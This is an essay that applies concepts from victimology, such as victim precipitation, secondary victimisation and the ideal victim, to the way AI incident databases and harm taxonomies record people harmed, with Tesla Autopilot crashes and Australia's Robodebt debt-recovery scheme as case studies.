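# What victimology offers to the classification of harms from AI systems

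## What victimology studies and the terms it uses

Victimology studies the people harmed by crime, how they came to be harmed, how it affects them, and how police, courts, companies and neighbours treat them afterwards. It grew out of criminology in the 1940s. In *The Vital Role of Victimology in the Rehabilitation of Offenders*, Fattah separates theoretical victimology, which studies victims' characteristics, their dealings with offenders and the effects of the crime, from applied victimology, which uses that knowledge to help victims and prevent further crime. Most schemes for classifying harm from AI systems start with the technical fault, the actor behind it or the type of damage. Victimology could be useful to people who record and classify these harms because it starts with the injured person instead.

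Not everything it has to lend is worth borrowing. The founders were mostly interested in what victims had done to bring the crime about.

### Victims as a cause of crime

The German criminologist Hans von Hentig (1940), in *Remarks on the Interaction of Perpetrator and Victim*, objected that his colleagues treated crime as something that simply falls on a person. He argued that there is often "a real mutuality" between killer and killed, or swindler and dupe, and that if there are born criminals there must also be "born victims". He sorted murder victims into four main types: depressed people, who lose their ordinary caution; greedy people, who lose it at the prospect of easy money; "wanton" women, whose sexuality, as he saw it, led them to their killers; and tormentors, who tyrannise a family until one of its members kills them. One example of the greedy type is a black-market sugar trader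 who in 1917 went alone at night into a wood near Dresden, carrying several thousand marks to buy smuggled sugar. Three youths killed and robbed him.

It is fair to note that the trader took a risk, but von Hentig's reasoning about women is much worse. He reported that women made up 56 per cent of 135 murder victims in Germany between 1928 and 1930, and that family murders in Chicago in 1926 and 1927 killed 42 wives and 13 husbands. He inferred that "female foibles" might play a part. But the figures don't record how the victims behaved, and a reader could just as well take them as evidence about husbands. Elsewhere in the article he described a child as the seducer in a case of incest. The rest of his evidence is largely notable trials that fit his types, with no comparison group of depressed or greedy people who were not murdered.

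He argued that a confidence man cannot cheat an honest person, because the trick works by offering the target a dishonest gain. He also noticed that victims keep quiet out of embarrassment, and quoted one criminal's guess that newspapers reported only one in ten sales of fake gold bricks to businessmen. His observation about silence has held up better than his claim about honesty. Criminologists now call harm that happens but never enters official records the *dark figure*.

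Beniamin Mendelsohn, whom many call the father of victimology, classified victims by how culpable they were. He is also usually credited with coining the field's name. Norgaard and Roebuck's *Theories of Victimisation* dates its first use to his 1947 lecture to the Romanian Psychiatric Society, while Fattah credits the American psychiatrist Fredric Wertham, who used it in a 1949 book.

The American criminologist Marvin Wolfgang found a way to count how often victims contributed to homicides. He studied 588 homicides committed in Philadelphia between 1948 and 1952 and found that in 26 per cent of them the person who died had been the first to use physical violence. He called these cases *victim-precipitated*. The term concerns only who struck first, not the victim's clothes, carelessness or bad company. *Beginning With Wolfgang* (Block and Block, 1991) describes the concept as influential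 but controversial. Much of the controversy arose because people applied it to cases well beyond Wolfgang's definition.

Norgaard and Roebuck describe two main criticisms of the theory of victim precipitation. The first is that it treats victim and offender as equals when they meet. If a woman hits a husband who has beaten her for years, and he kills her, the theory ignores the years of abuse and classes her as having precipitated the killing because she struck first. The second is that the theory encourages victim blaming, in which others hold the victim wholly or partly responsible for the crime. Blaming victims can comfort people by letting them believe they are safe as long as they behave differently. It can also arise because people commonly overestimate the role of someone's character and underestimate that of their circumstances. Norgaard and Roebuck cite a Canadian judge who, ruling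 on a sexual assault, remarked that people need to "exercise extreme care when out drinking in public". Survivors who are blamed tend to suffer more distress and are less likely to report a later crime, so victim blaming also makes crime records less complete.

Fattah still defends the study of what victims do. On this view, many crimes are the end of a chain of interactions, and nobody can explain why an offender attacked a particular person on a particular day by studying only the offender. Potential victims' habits also affect how many opportunities for crime exist, which matters for prevention. The dispute is about whether one can describe a causal contribution without assigning fault. In principle one can, but the vocabulary makes it hard in practice. The forms of contribution that Fattah takes from the pioneers include negligence, carelessness, recklessness and imprudence, which are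 all terms of fault.

In 1979, Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson offered a less accusing account, routine activity theory. They argued that the risk of crime rises when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is there to step in. Including the guardian is useful because it draws attention to a third party who could have prevented the harm. Critics reply that the theory still implies that targets should make themselves less suitable, and that it leaves out differences of power among the three.

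### From contribution to treatment

Interest in what victims need came largely from outside the universities. *Victims, victimization and victimology* (Dignan, 2005) traces it to several groups. Penal reformers such as Margery Fry campaigned in the 1950s for the state to compensate victims. Activists in the women's movement set up refuges and rape crisis centres, and drew attention to how badly the criminal justice system dealt with domestic violence and rape. Governments began to survey the public about crimes they had suffered, whether or not they had reported them. Institutions followed quickly. According to the chronology in Dussich's *Victimology*, New Zealand passed the first compensation act in 1963, and the first three victim assistance programmes opened in the United States in 1972. Dussich put the number of such programmes worldwide at about 20,000 by the mid-2000s.

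The surveys showed criminologists crimes that victims had not reported to the police. According to Dignan, victims in England and Wales did not report 57 per cent of conventional crimes in 2002–03. Many thought the incident was trivial or expected nothing from the police, but for some serious crimes, including robbery, the main reason was that victims considered the matter private. The surveys also had a dark figure of unrecorded crime. The British one left out children under 16, people in institutions and homeless people, and it did not cover fraud or internet crime.

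The radical criminologist Richard Quinney raised a more theoretical challenge in 1972 when he asked, "Who is the victim?" Early victimologists had assumed that the criminal law gave an obvious answer. Quinney and other radicals argued that the state and the legal system help to decide who counts as a victim, and that the state can itself victimise people. Later writers, who called their approach critical victimology, asked who has the power to label someone a victim, and how gender, race and class affect whether others accept the label.

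The word "victim" also has critics. In *Free the victim*, the Dutch criminologist Jan van Dijk (2009) points out that it comes from the Latin for a sacrificial animal, whereas Chinese and Japanese speakers use a more neutral term, the harmed party. He argues that Western societies offer sympathy to people who accept a passive and forgiving role, and often withdraw it from those who do not. He draws on the stories of eleven high-profile victims, including Natascha Kampusch, who was held captive in Austria for eight years and rejected the word for herself. He acknowledges that this material supports only tentative conclusions. Many people who have lived through violence prefer "survivor", but "victim" remains the ordinary term in law, which gives it an exact meaning.

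### Definitions in law

Article 1 of the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2023)2* (2023), addressed to the governments of its member states, contains a convenient set of modern definitions.

- A *victim* is a natural person who has suffered harm, whether physical, mental, emotional or economic, "directly caused by a criminal offence". The term also covers family members of someone whose death an offence directly caused, if they suffered harm as a result of the death.
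- *Repeat victimisation* occurs when the same person is the victim of more than one criminal offence over a specific period. The offender may be the same each time, or different offenders may commit similar offences.
- *Secondary victimisation* is victimisation that results from how public or private institutions, and other individuals, respond to the victim, and not directly from the offence.

The term "natural person" in Article 1 excludes companies, associations and newspapers, however much they lose. The article counts relatives as victims only when someone has died, so the parents of a child who survives an assault are not victims under it. Victimologists call bereaved relatives *indirect victims*, a term the article does not use. Dignan asks whether this category should extend to witnesses, rescuers and even the children of burgled households. Some authors call all these people "secondary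 victims", a term easily confused with secondary victimisation. A rape survivor whom the police disbelieve suffers secondary victimisation, but she is a direct victim.

The inclusion of private institutions matters because an employer, an insurer or an online platform can make things worse for a victim as easily as a court can. The definition of repeat victimisation gives no length for the "specific period", so whoever counts the cases has to choose one. Under the Recommendation, governments should also assess each victim's needs individually and offer help whether or not the offender has been identified or caught.

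The Council of Europe's definition still requires an offence, which is its most restrictive condition. When a faulty automated system cuts off someone's income, there is often no criminal offence, so that person is not a victim under the definition, however serious the consequences.

The United Nations had already recognised such victims in 1985, when its General Assembly adopted a Declaration on justice for victims. Part A concerns victims of crime. Part B concerns victims of abuse of power, meaning people who have suffered harm, individually or collectively, through acts or omissions that "do not yet constitute violations of national criminal laws" but do violate internationally recognised norms on human rights. However, the Declaration is not a treaty, and Part B does little more than encourage states to consider putting such norms into their own law and providing remedies. Because Part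 B covers only violations of these norms, it may exclude a merely incompetent decision. The victimologist Dussich defines abuse of power more strictly, as harm that is the "direct and intentional result" of misused power. Under that definition, an agency that injured thousands of people through carelessness would not have abused its power.

Some victimologists don't require wrongdoing for someone to count as a victim. According to a course by the online education platform FutureLearn, Mendelsohn wanted a "general victimology" that would include the casualties of accidents and natural disasters. Dussich defines a "general victim" as someone harmed by a person, an event, an organisation or a natural phenomenon. This definition easily covers people harmed by AI systems, but it also covers people harmed by earthquakes, and is so wide that it gives little help in deciding who, if anyone, owes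 the injured person something.

European Union law on victims' rights still concerns victims of crime. According to the European Judicial Network's *Revised Victims’ Rights Directive adopted* (2026), the Council adopted a revision of the 2012 Victims' Rights Directive on 8 June 2026. Member states have 24 months to put most of it into national law. EMN Belgium's *The new Directive on the rights, support and protection of victims* (2026) lists the main changes, including a single helpline number for the whole Union, online reporting of certain offences, better access to legal aid and compensation, and in some circumstances reporting through third parties. The preamble of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2012/29/EU* (2026) gives one reason for the changes, which is that people sometimes suffer harm, for example from cybercrime,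 without knowing they are victims of a crime.

### The ideal victim

A person's legal status as a victim is separate from the sympathy they receive. In *The Ideal Victim*, the Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie (1986) asked which people others most readily accept as victims after a crime against them. His answer was an old woman on her way home at midday after looking after her sick sister. A big man hits her on the head, grabs her purse and spends the money on drugs.

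The University of Law lists five attributes in its account of Christie's example. The old woman is weak compared with the man, she is doing something respectable, nobody could blame her for being in the street in the middle of the day, the man is big and bad, and he is a stranger to her. Dignan adds a sixth, that the victim must have enough power or sympathy to be heard without threatening strong vested interests. Christie's counter-example is a young man in a bar whom an acquaintance hits, and who would probably get less sympathy than the old woman even if his injuries were worse.

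Christie's "ideal" victim is the one best placed to win recognition, not the typical one. Dignan contrasts this stereotype with British survey figures from the early 2000s. Men were twice as likely as women to suffer violence, and men aged 16 to 24 were most at risk. Very old people were among the least likely to be assaulted. Victims often lived in the same poor districts as offenders, and people who admitted to recent violence were much more likely to suffer it themselves. The surveys measured who gets hurt, not who gets sympathy, so they do not test Christie's claim about recognition. *The ideal victim through other(s') eyes* (2022) notes that Christie's chapter gave no support for why these particular traits should matter so much. The attributes are best treated as a list of things to check when some people get recognition and others with similar injuries do not.

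The stereotype also includes an ideal offender, and companies and government departments fit that image poorly. Dignan observes that in many cases of corporate wrongdoing, neither the law nor the public clearly regards the conduct as criminal, and that the victims may not know what happened to them or may be unwilling to admit they were cheated. People who die in police custody, and their relatives, also struggle for recognition as victims, because the offender would be the state.

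Christie illustrated awareness with a story about himself. When he was asked to lecture on victims, he found it hard to remember ever having been one. Then he recalled a summer night in Finland when a colleague challenged a group of criminologists to a race down to a lake and back. Only Christie accepted, and he lost badly and felt like a loser. He decided he had been a victim only after he learned that his colleague was a Swedish running champion.

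## How AI harm taxonomies and incident databases describe the people harmed

AI incident databases record events, usually ones that journalists have already written about. An editor or a program turns the story into an entry with a date, a place, a system and a company. How much a reader can learn about the person harmed depends on the database and on which classification scheme, or taxonomy, someone has applied to the entry.

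### What the databases record

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and modeled it on aviation safety records, hoping that companies would stop repeating each other's mistakes. Aviation has professional crash investigators, but the database relies mainly on news and trade reports, which anyone can submit and editors then review (Richards, Benn and Zilka, *From Incidents to Insights*, 2025).

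AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a public repository with a wider remit that also takes in court filings and research reports. It holds more than 2,200 incidents, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to group related news stories and write a summary and labels for each group.

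*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions used by AI incident databases. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system. The OECD defines an incident as harm that has happened, including injury, damage to property and breaches of human rights, though its monitor also logs hazards. AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and that causes or could cause harm.

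None of these definitions requires a criminal offence, so all three collections can include people whom the Council of Europe's definition of a victim leaves out. AIAAIC requires the event to be sudden and public, so its definition is less suited to harm that builds up slowly or that victims keep to themselves.

All three definitions describe events, though, and the number of people an event affects varies widely. One entry may concern a single driver. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes another in which the Dutch tax authority's fraud-prediction system wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits and pushed many of them into debt. Sidhu and colleagues list counting the harm that one model spreads across many people as an unsolved problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues failures of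 AI agents (systems that act through software tools), does specify its unit of counting as "a registry record, not an article, victim, repository, or download".

The AI Incident Database has the most direct field for victims, a list of the parties that the system allegedly harmed, beside the names of its developer and deployer (the party that put it to use). Editors fill in this list freely. In *Incident 105*, a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a pickup truck on a California freeway in 2019. The crash killed a fifteen-year-old. The list gives his name, another person's name, and "California public". *Incident 230*, about a driver who died when his Tesla hit a truck in Florida, lists his name and "Tesla users". Presumably the editors added the groups because the same fault could endanger other people. But from the list alone, a reader cannot tell who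 died, who was hurt and who was only at risk.

The other two databases have broader labels. AIAAIC's labels, as Golpayegani and colleagues describe them, cover the system's sector, technology and purpose, and its effects on individuals, society, the environment and the provider. The OECD monitor's labels, according to Kumar and colleagues, cover the type of harm, its severity, the stakeholders affected and the location. Personal details tend to appear in the text rather than the labels. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Kills Woman in Texas Home* (2026) includes the victim's name, her age (76) and the fact that she was inside her own house when the car hit it. The entry then justifies its classification as an incident by discussing whether Autopilot is an AI system and whether it led directly to the death.

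### What the taxonomies classify

Sidhu and colleagues sort the main taxonomies by whether they classify the causes of an incident or the harm that followed.

The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF) is used to work out what failed in an AI system. Its users record what the system was for (such as face recognition), the technique behind it (such as a particular type of neural network), and the technical cause of the fault (such as bias in the data). They mark each label "known" or "potential", depending on how certain they are of it. An engineer could use these records to avoid the same fault. GMF has no labels for the people harmed, which is reasonable given its purpose.

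*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathered 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications (since expanded to 1,725 from 74) and sorted them in two ways. Its causal taxonomy, usually called the MIT causal taxonomy, records whether the cause of a risk was a human, an AI system or "other", whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment.

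In the causal taxonomy, the label "human" covers an engineer who cuts corners, a fraudster, and a user who trusts the system too much. The user may have both caused the harm and suffered it, but the label does not record that overlap. Wolfgang's count of victim-precipitated homicides in Philadelphia at least showed that the person killed had struck first.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, publishes a framework for classifying AI harm. Its definition requires an entity that experienced a harm event or harm issue, and a direct link between that harm and the behaviour of an AI system. The entity can be "a person, place, or thing". In the framework, Hoffmann and Frase separate *tangible* harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, such as a broken arm or lost income, from *intangible* harm, such as distress or a damaged reputation.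 They also separate harm that happened from harm that could have happened. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, and if the junction is empty, it is a harm issue.

Counting only harms that involve an AI system can seem odd from the victim's perspective, because other tools can cause the same harm. For decades, doctors estimated kidney function with a formula that included a multiplier for race, which underestimated the risk to Black patients and probably affected tens of thousands of people. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as AI harm, because the formula is not AI. That rule is sensible for a study of AI, but the patients would have suffered the same harm if a neural network had made the estimates.

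CSET's adaptation of its framework for the AI Incident Database includes several fields that a victimologist would want. Annotators record how many people were injured, whether a child was involved and, if a system treated groups differently, on what basis. The only intangible harms they record are detrimental content, differential treatment, and harm to rights or democratic norms. They do not record psychological harm, although Hoffmann and Frase give deepfake pornography as an example of AI harm that is reputational and psychological. Hoffmann and Frase explain that they chose categories that turn up often, interest policymakers and are fairly easy to judge from reports. These reasons are fair, but they mean that whether a harm is counted depends partly on how easily an annotator can identify it from a news story.

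The first edition of the CSET taxonomy was cruder. It had a true-or-false field for whether anyone had died, and the AI Incident Database shows eight of 100 incidents marked "true". It also had a field for the "nature of end user", which contains the word "Amateur" in the database's entry on a 2016 crash that killed a Tesla driver, the first known death in a car with Autopilot switched on.

The domain taxonomy, the other half of the work by Slattery and colleagues, sorts risks by type into seven domains, such as discrimination, misinformation and misuse, and 24 subdomains. These mix hazards with harms, which can produce strange results for real incidents. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 525* describes a Tesla that crashed on city streets in 2019 and injured its driver, who sued the company and won nothing. The Japanese version of the entry, *インシデント 525*, shows that a program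 assigned it to the subdomain "Overreliance and unsafe use".

The code is defensible, since the driver was using the self-driving mode outside the conditions that the software supported. But it describes the driver's conduct and leaves out the injury. "Unsafe use" resembles the carelessness and imprudence that early victimologists looked for in victims. The program could also have assigned "Lack of capability or robustness", which would have attributed the fault to the car. Either choice involves a judgement about blame, although the taxonomy has a separate causal half for such questions.

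Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, wanted a classification that the general public could use. More than 25 volunteers worked on it, starting from AIAAIC's cases. They made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents, measured how far the annotators agreed, and rewrote definitions that caused disputes. They had not yet tried it on people outside the group. The result has nine types of harm:

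- autonomy
- physical
- psychological
- reputational
- financial and business
- human rights and civil liberties
- societal and cultural
- political and economic
- environmental

These types contain 69 specific harms, and annotators can assign as many to an incident as apply. Many describe what happened to a person in terms that person might use, including trauma, loss of livelihood, loss of benefits and loss of dignity. This makes the scheme the closest to a victim's own account. It still depends on what reporters chose to write, because annotators may call a harm "actual" only when the sources explicitly state that it occurred. If no article mentions that a family is in debt, the debt is at most "potential". Some of the old vocabulary also survives in the definition of over-reliance, which refers to "obsessive belief" in a system's accuracy and to "complacency" as one result.

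A few newer schemes classify victims as well as harms. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, list the entities that can suffer harm, including living and dead individuals, employees and customers, marginalised groups, public institutions, animals, and extraterrestrial life. They also argue that the severity of a harm should depend partly on how long it lasts and whether it is reversible, both of which would matter to someone recovering from an injury.

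Using several taxonomies at once can be reasonable, since they help answer different questions. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* currently includes CSET's, GMF and MIT's, and each remains under the control of the people who contributed it. Sidhu and colleagues explain that this policy is based on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. They also report that nobody has applied any of the taxonomies to the full database.

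The three Tesla entries mentioned above illustrate the consequences. Incident 105 has codes from all three taxonomies, Incident 230 from GMF and MIT, and Incident 525 from MIT alone. A researcher studying how often children are involved in such crashes could use CSET's field for Incident 105, but that field is not filled in for the other two. MIT's AI Incident Tracker gets around the shortage of annotators by having a language model classify the reports and score the severity of the harm in ten categories, though the model can use only the information in the reports.

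### Who the harmed groups are

Richards and colleagues studied who is harmed across the whole AI Incident Database, a question the taxonomies mostly don't address. They downloaded the database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Two of them read the description and list of harmed parties for every incident, developed categories as they went, and checked each other's labels for consistency. They ended up with eight groups.

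- *Users* come to harm as direct users of an AI product.
- *Participants* encounter an AI system only because they are doing something else, such as applying for a job.
- *The public* come to harm in ordinary civic life, which nobody can opt out of, such as walking down the street or visiting a hospital.
- *Prominent* people come to harm because they are well known, for example when someone impersonates them with a deepfake.
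- *Vulnerable individuals* come to harm as a result of a protected characteristic.
- *Employees* come to harm while doing a job.
- *Organisations* suffer significant losses of money or reputation.
- *Nature* covers explicit harm to animals or the environment, as when an AI monitoring system misses poachers who are hunting rhinos.

The public appeared in 39 per cent of incidents, users in 35 per cent and vulnerable individuals in 34 per cent. These groups overlap. Richards and colleagues give the example of a student, who counts as vulnerable as a child, and as a member of the public because children cannot avoid going to school.

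Most of these categories describe a person's relation to the system, which is a major advantage over a list of injuries. A driver chooses to switch on Autopilot and can reduce the risk by reading the manual, but a pedestrian can do neither. The boundaries are debatable, since a customer in a shop counts as a participant but the victim of a scam counts as a member of the public. Even so, the categories separate people who use a system from people who are only exposed to it, and most of the taxonomies do not.

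The percentages are shares of incidents, not of people, so the Dutch childcare case and a crash with one casualty count equally. They also include only incidents that the news covered and someone then submitted. Richards and colleagues point out that the media favour surprising or controversial stories and may reflect some harmed groups more than others, and that harms nobody has yet investigated or put into words are likely to be missing. Only a small fraction of reported incidents reaches the database, and almost all of those reports are in English.

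The people who submit reports also introduce bias. A few have submitted hundreds, and one of them told Richards and colleagues that they stop looking for articles on an incident when new ones add nothing or when they run out of time. Seven incidents concern ShotSpotter, a product police use to locate gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspect this number reflects the interests of the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports.

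Tesla crashes are another example. They make up 41 of the 174 incidents in which a big technology company had both built and deployed the system and users were harmed. This does not mean that cars cause nearly a quarter of the harm that such companies do to their users. A car crash is visible and dated, and the police attend it, whereas someone who loses a job opportunity to a screening program may never find out. Crime surveys showed criminologists offences that victims had not reported, but all three databases depend on published sources and have no comparable survey. The 39 per cent therefore cannot show how likely the public are to be harmed, or even that they are harmed more often than users.

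### The trouble with "vulnerable"

The 34 per cent figure has another problem, which is how Richards and colleagues define the category. They describe a vulnerable individual as someone "harmed as a result of protected characteristic", meaning a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race or disability. Yet one of their examples is a person who suffers disproportionately because they are poor, and poverty is not a protected characteristic under Britain's Equality Act or much other discrimination law. CSET's annotators have stretched the term as well. Their field for differential treatment is supposed to cover only protected characteristics, but the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show nine incidents under "financial means" and eight under "geography", alongside 43 under race and 21 under sex.

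This stretching of the legal term suggests that people who read these cases notice a kind of vulnerability it does not cover. Victimologists use "vulnerability" to mean a higher chance of being harmed, or of being harmed badly, which can come from a person's situation as easily as from a trait. Someone may be recently bereaved, deep in debt, or dependent on a single benefit payment, and none of these is a protected characteristic. Everyone has an age, a sex and a race, so having these protected characteristics cannot by itself make a person vulnerable.

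The definition also leaves the coder to decide whether the trait caused the harm. Age is a protected characteristic, but the car would have hit the 76-year-old Texas woman's house whoever lived there. She would probably not count as vulnerable, although older people are often less able to survive a serious injury. The category better fits an elderly person whom scammers target because of their age. The 34 per cent is therefore closer to a measure of how often a trait attracted the harm than of how often the people harmed were vulnerable.

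### One crash under each scheme

The AI Incident Database and the OECD record different details of the same crash. According to the AI Incident Database (Incident 1686), a Tesla Model S, reportedly with Autopilot on, hit a parked SUV in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, killing one person and seriously injuring another who was standing nearby. OECD's *US Court Upholds $243 Million Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) adds that the dead woman was 22, that the injured man was her boyfriend, and that a US federal judge upheld a jury's verdict holding the system partly responsible. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Failure and Data Suppression Lead to Fatal Crash* (2026) mentions evidence that the company withheld crucial crash data, which impeded investigations.

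The codes below are illustrations that follow each scheme's published definitions or labels. They are not the codes that the databases assigned.

| Scheme | What it is for | Likely code for the crash | What the code reveals about the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | What failed | Goal: driving assistance. Method: image recognition. Failure: did not prevent a collision with a parked car, with the technical cause marked "potential" | Nothing |
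| MIT causal taxonomy (Slattery and colleagues) | Who or what caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, and when it arose | "Human", "AI" or "other"; unintentional; after deployment | Nothing |
| MIT domain taxonomy (Slattery and colleagues) | Type of hazard or harm | "Lack of capability or robustness", or "Overreliance and unsafe use" | Nothing |
| CSET taxonomy for the AI Incident Database (Hoffmann and Frase) | Type of harm, and whether it happened | Tangible harm event; physical injury and property damage; transport sector; a human able to intervene | They were identifiable people; how many were hurt; no child recorded |
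| Abercrombie and colleagues | Type of harm, in terms for the general public | Loss of life, bodily injury and property damage, all "actual" | One died and one was injured |
| Richards and colleagues | Which group was harmed | Public | They were bystanders, not users |
| OECD monitor | Harm, severity, stakeholders and place | Death and injury; general public; United States | One died, one was injured, and they were bystanders |

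The schemes do not contradict each other much. Combining the CSET, Abercrombie and Richards codes would give an analyst a reasonable outline of the people harmed, but several facts would still be missing.

The man was a direct victim because the car injured him, and an indirect one because it killed his girlfriend. A list of harmed parties would put their names side by side without showing the relationship between them. In Incident 105, the two people named share a surname, but the list does not show whether they were related. Editors can include relatives, and one tag that Richards and colleagues quote names a particular person's family. But the list does not record indirect victims separately, so nobody can search for the bereaved or count them.

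Another question is whether either victim had suffered such harm before, or did so again. The databases assign numbers to incidents, and the AI Incident Database also has pages that link named parties to their incidents. These could be used to count repeat victims, but only if editors used the same name each time and entered each harm as a separate incident. Instead, editors use broad labels that overlap, such as "Tesla users" and "Tesla drivers".

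Counting database entries doesn't show how many people were harmed. The OECD monitor holds at least two entries for the Key Largo crash, both from 2026, because the courts and the press returned to it seven years later. A careless analyst could count the same woman's death twice. Duplicate entries are not difficult to fix. Kumar and colleagues found 115 among 602 candidates for their own registry and merged them. But they were merging events, and an equally careful check for duplicate people would need fields that identify each person.

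The schemes also lack a clear place for what happened to the victims afterwards. The withheld crash data matters to anyone trying to find out how they were injured or how a relative died. Under Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy, an annotator might label the withholding "loss of right to due process". But the taxonomy's definition of harm covers damage that results from the use of an AI, algorithmic or automated system, and Tesla's handling of the evidence was a company decision. Even if the annotator used the label, it would also apply to someone police had arrested because of a faulty face match, and nothing would mark the Tesla case as secondary victimisation.

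## Robodebt: harm from how an institution treated the people it had wronged

Robodebt was the popular name for a debt-recovery scheme that the Australian government ran between 2015 and 2019. A computer system compared what people told the benefits agency, Centrelink, with what their employers told the tax office. The government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients. A court ruling in 2019 showed that the scheme was unlawful, and a royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, reported on it in 2023.

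Robodebt is an unusually well documented case of secondary victimisation, which is further harm caused by how institutions respond to a victim. Many people received demands for money they did not owe, and when they objected they met disbelief, delay and accusations of cheating. The original and secondary harms are harder to separate here than after a burglary, because the department that had wronged people also handled their complaints.

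### How averaging created a debt

Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but employers had to give the tax office only a total for the year. Before Robodebt, when benefit and tax records disagreed, compliance officers picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked their employers for details. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces much of the overview of the commission's report, Robodebt instead used income averaging. If a recipient did not explain the difference, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's actual income.

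A simplified example shows the problem (the real payment rules were more complicated). Suppose a benefit is worth $500 a fortnight. Recipients can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and they lose 50 cents for each dollar above that. A woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly receives $500 in each. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 in each of the other 13. She owes nothing. Her employer reports $26,000 and gives the whole year as the period of employment, which the rules allowed. The calculation then runs as follows:

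- Assumed income: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- Assumed reduction in benefit: ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 a fortnight
- Assumed overpayment: $450 × 13 = $5,850
- Total with the scheme's 10 per cent penalty: $6,435

Averaging can also favour the recipient. Under the same rules, a man who claims all year and earns nothing one fortnight and $200 the next should lose $50 every second fortnight, but because his average is $100, averaging would deduct nothing. Averaging creates false debts when it spreads wages from fortnights in which someone earned too much to qualify across fortnights in which they earned little or nothing. People who move between benefits and full-time work are therefore the most exposed.

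Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023) report in *Robodebt* that only 2 to 6 per cent of people on the two main payments had stable earnings. They estimate from partial data that averaging would give the wrong answer about half the time. Some recipients had been overpaid, but the department does not seem to have worked out how many. None of the demands had a legal basis, and many were also for the wrong amount.

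Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. Clarke and colleagues cite a Senate committee's figure of 433,000 people. The government eventually had to repay or cancel debts worth 1.751 billion Australian dollars.

Robodebt used a simple arithmetic averaging rule and no machine learning. Carney thinks it a stretch even to call it automated decision-making, since it mostly took an existing data match and removed the human investigators. Hoffmann and Frase would probably exclude it from AI harm, as they do the kidney formula, though AIAAIC's remit includes automation. The case is still relevant to AI systems because much of the harm came from what the department built around the calculation. The department went from reviewing 20,000 files a year to sending 20,000 letters a week, and it left the recipients to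 find the mistakes.

### The letter, the payslips and the debt collectors

The first letter told recipients to go online and confirm or correct the tax office's annual income figure. It went to the address Centrelink held, which could be years out of date. It gave no phone number for the team responsible, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* attributes this to a deliberate decision to force people online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, and the system averaged the income of those who did not. Others confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, but were not warned that the system would then average it. By late January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online process.

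The missing phone number was part of the first harm rather than poor complaint handling, because people did not yet have a debt to complain about. The letter's design made it more likely that they would be given one.

The demand for payslips is harder to classify because the department made it both before and after raising debts. Recipients had to prove what they had earned in particular fortnights, in some cases more than seven years earlier according to Clarke and colleagues, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want a former boss to know that they had claimed benefits. This reversed burden of proof helped to create the debts. Making the same demand of people who were disputing a debt was secondary victimisation.

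Centrelink also disbelieved people who disputed their debts. One shift worker told a Senate inquiry that Centrelink had advised them to guess their earnings each fortnight, then told them they owed a large debt, and that handing over payslips made no difference. A recipient quoted by The Canberra Times spent hours on the phone and found that "no one would listen". Clarke and colleagues found many reports of people waiting three to six hours for someone to answer their call.

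The department could take repayments from a current benefit or a tax refund. It also passed 305,977 of the debts to private collectors, who recovered about 11 per cent of their value. Some people first heard of their debt from a collector. Commissioner Catherine Holmes said the collectors were only doing what debt collectors do, and blamed the government for "unleashing them on social security recipients" (The New Daily, 2023).

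Most creditors try to collect unpaid debts, so the first call from a collector is best seen as a continuation of the original harm. A call made after the person has disputed the debt is different. Until early 2017, the department did not pause recovery during its internal reviews, so it was pursuing people for money while still deciding whether they owed it.

### Objecting to the debt

From the beginning, ministers had presented the scheme as a way to catch cheats. In January 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". In December 2016 and January 2017 the press reported many demonstrably wrong debts. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Instead the government attacked complainants in the media and maintained that nothing about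 its method had changed. Clarke and colleagues report that the minister then in charge released personal information from departmental records to discredit one complainant.

The release of the records is the clearest secondary victimisation in the case. It happened because someone had complained, and refunding a debt would not undo it. Ministers were also telling the public that recipients had taken money they did not deserve. This made it harder for other recipients to be recognised as victims, because Christie's ideal victim is blameless.

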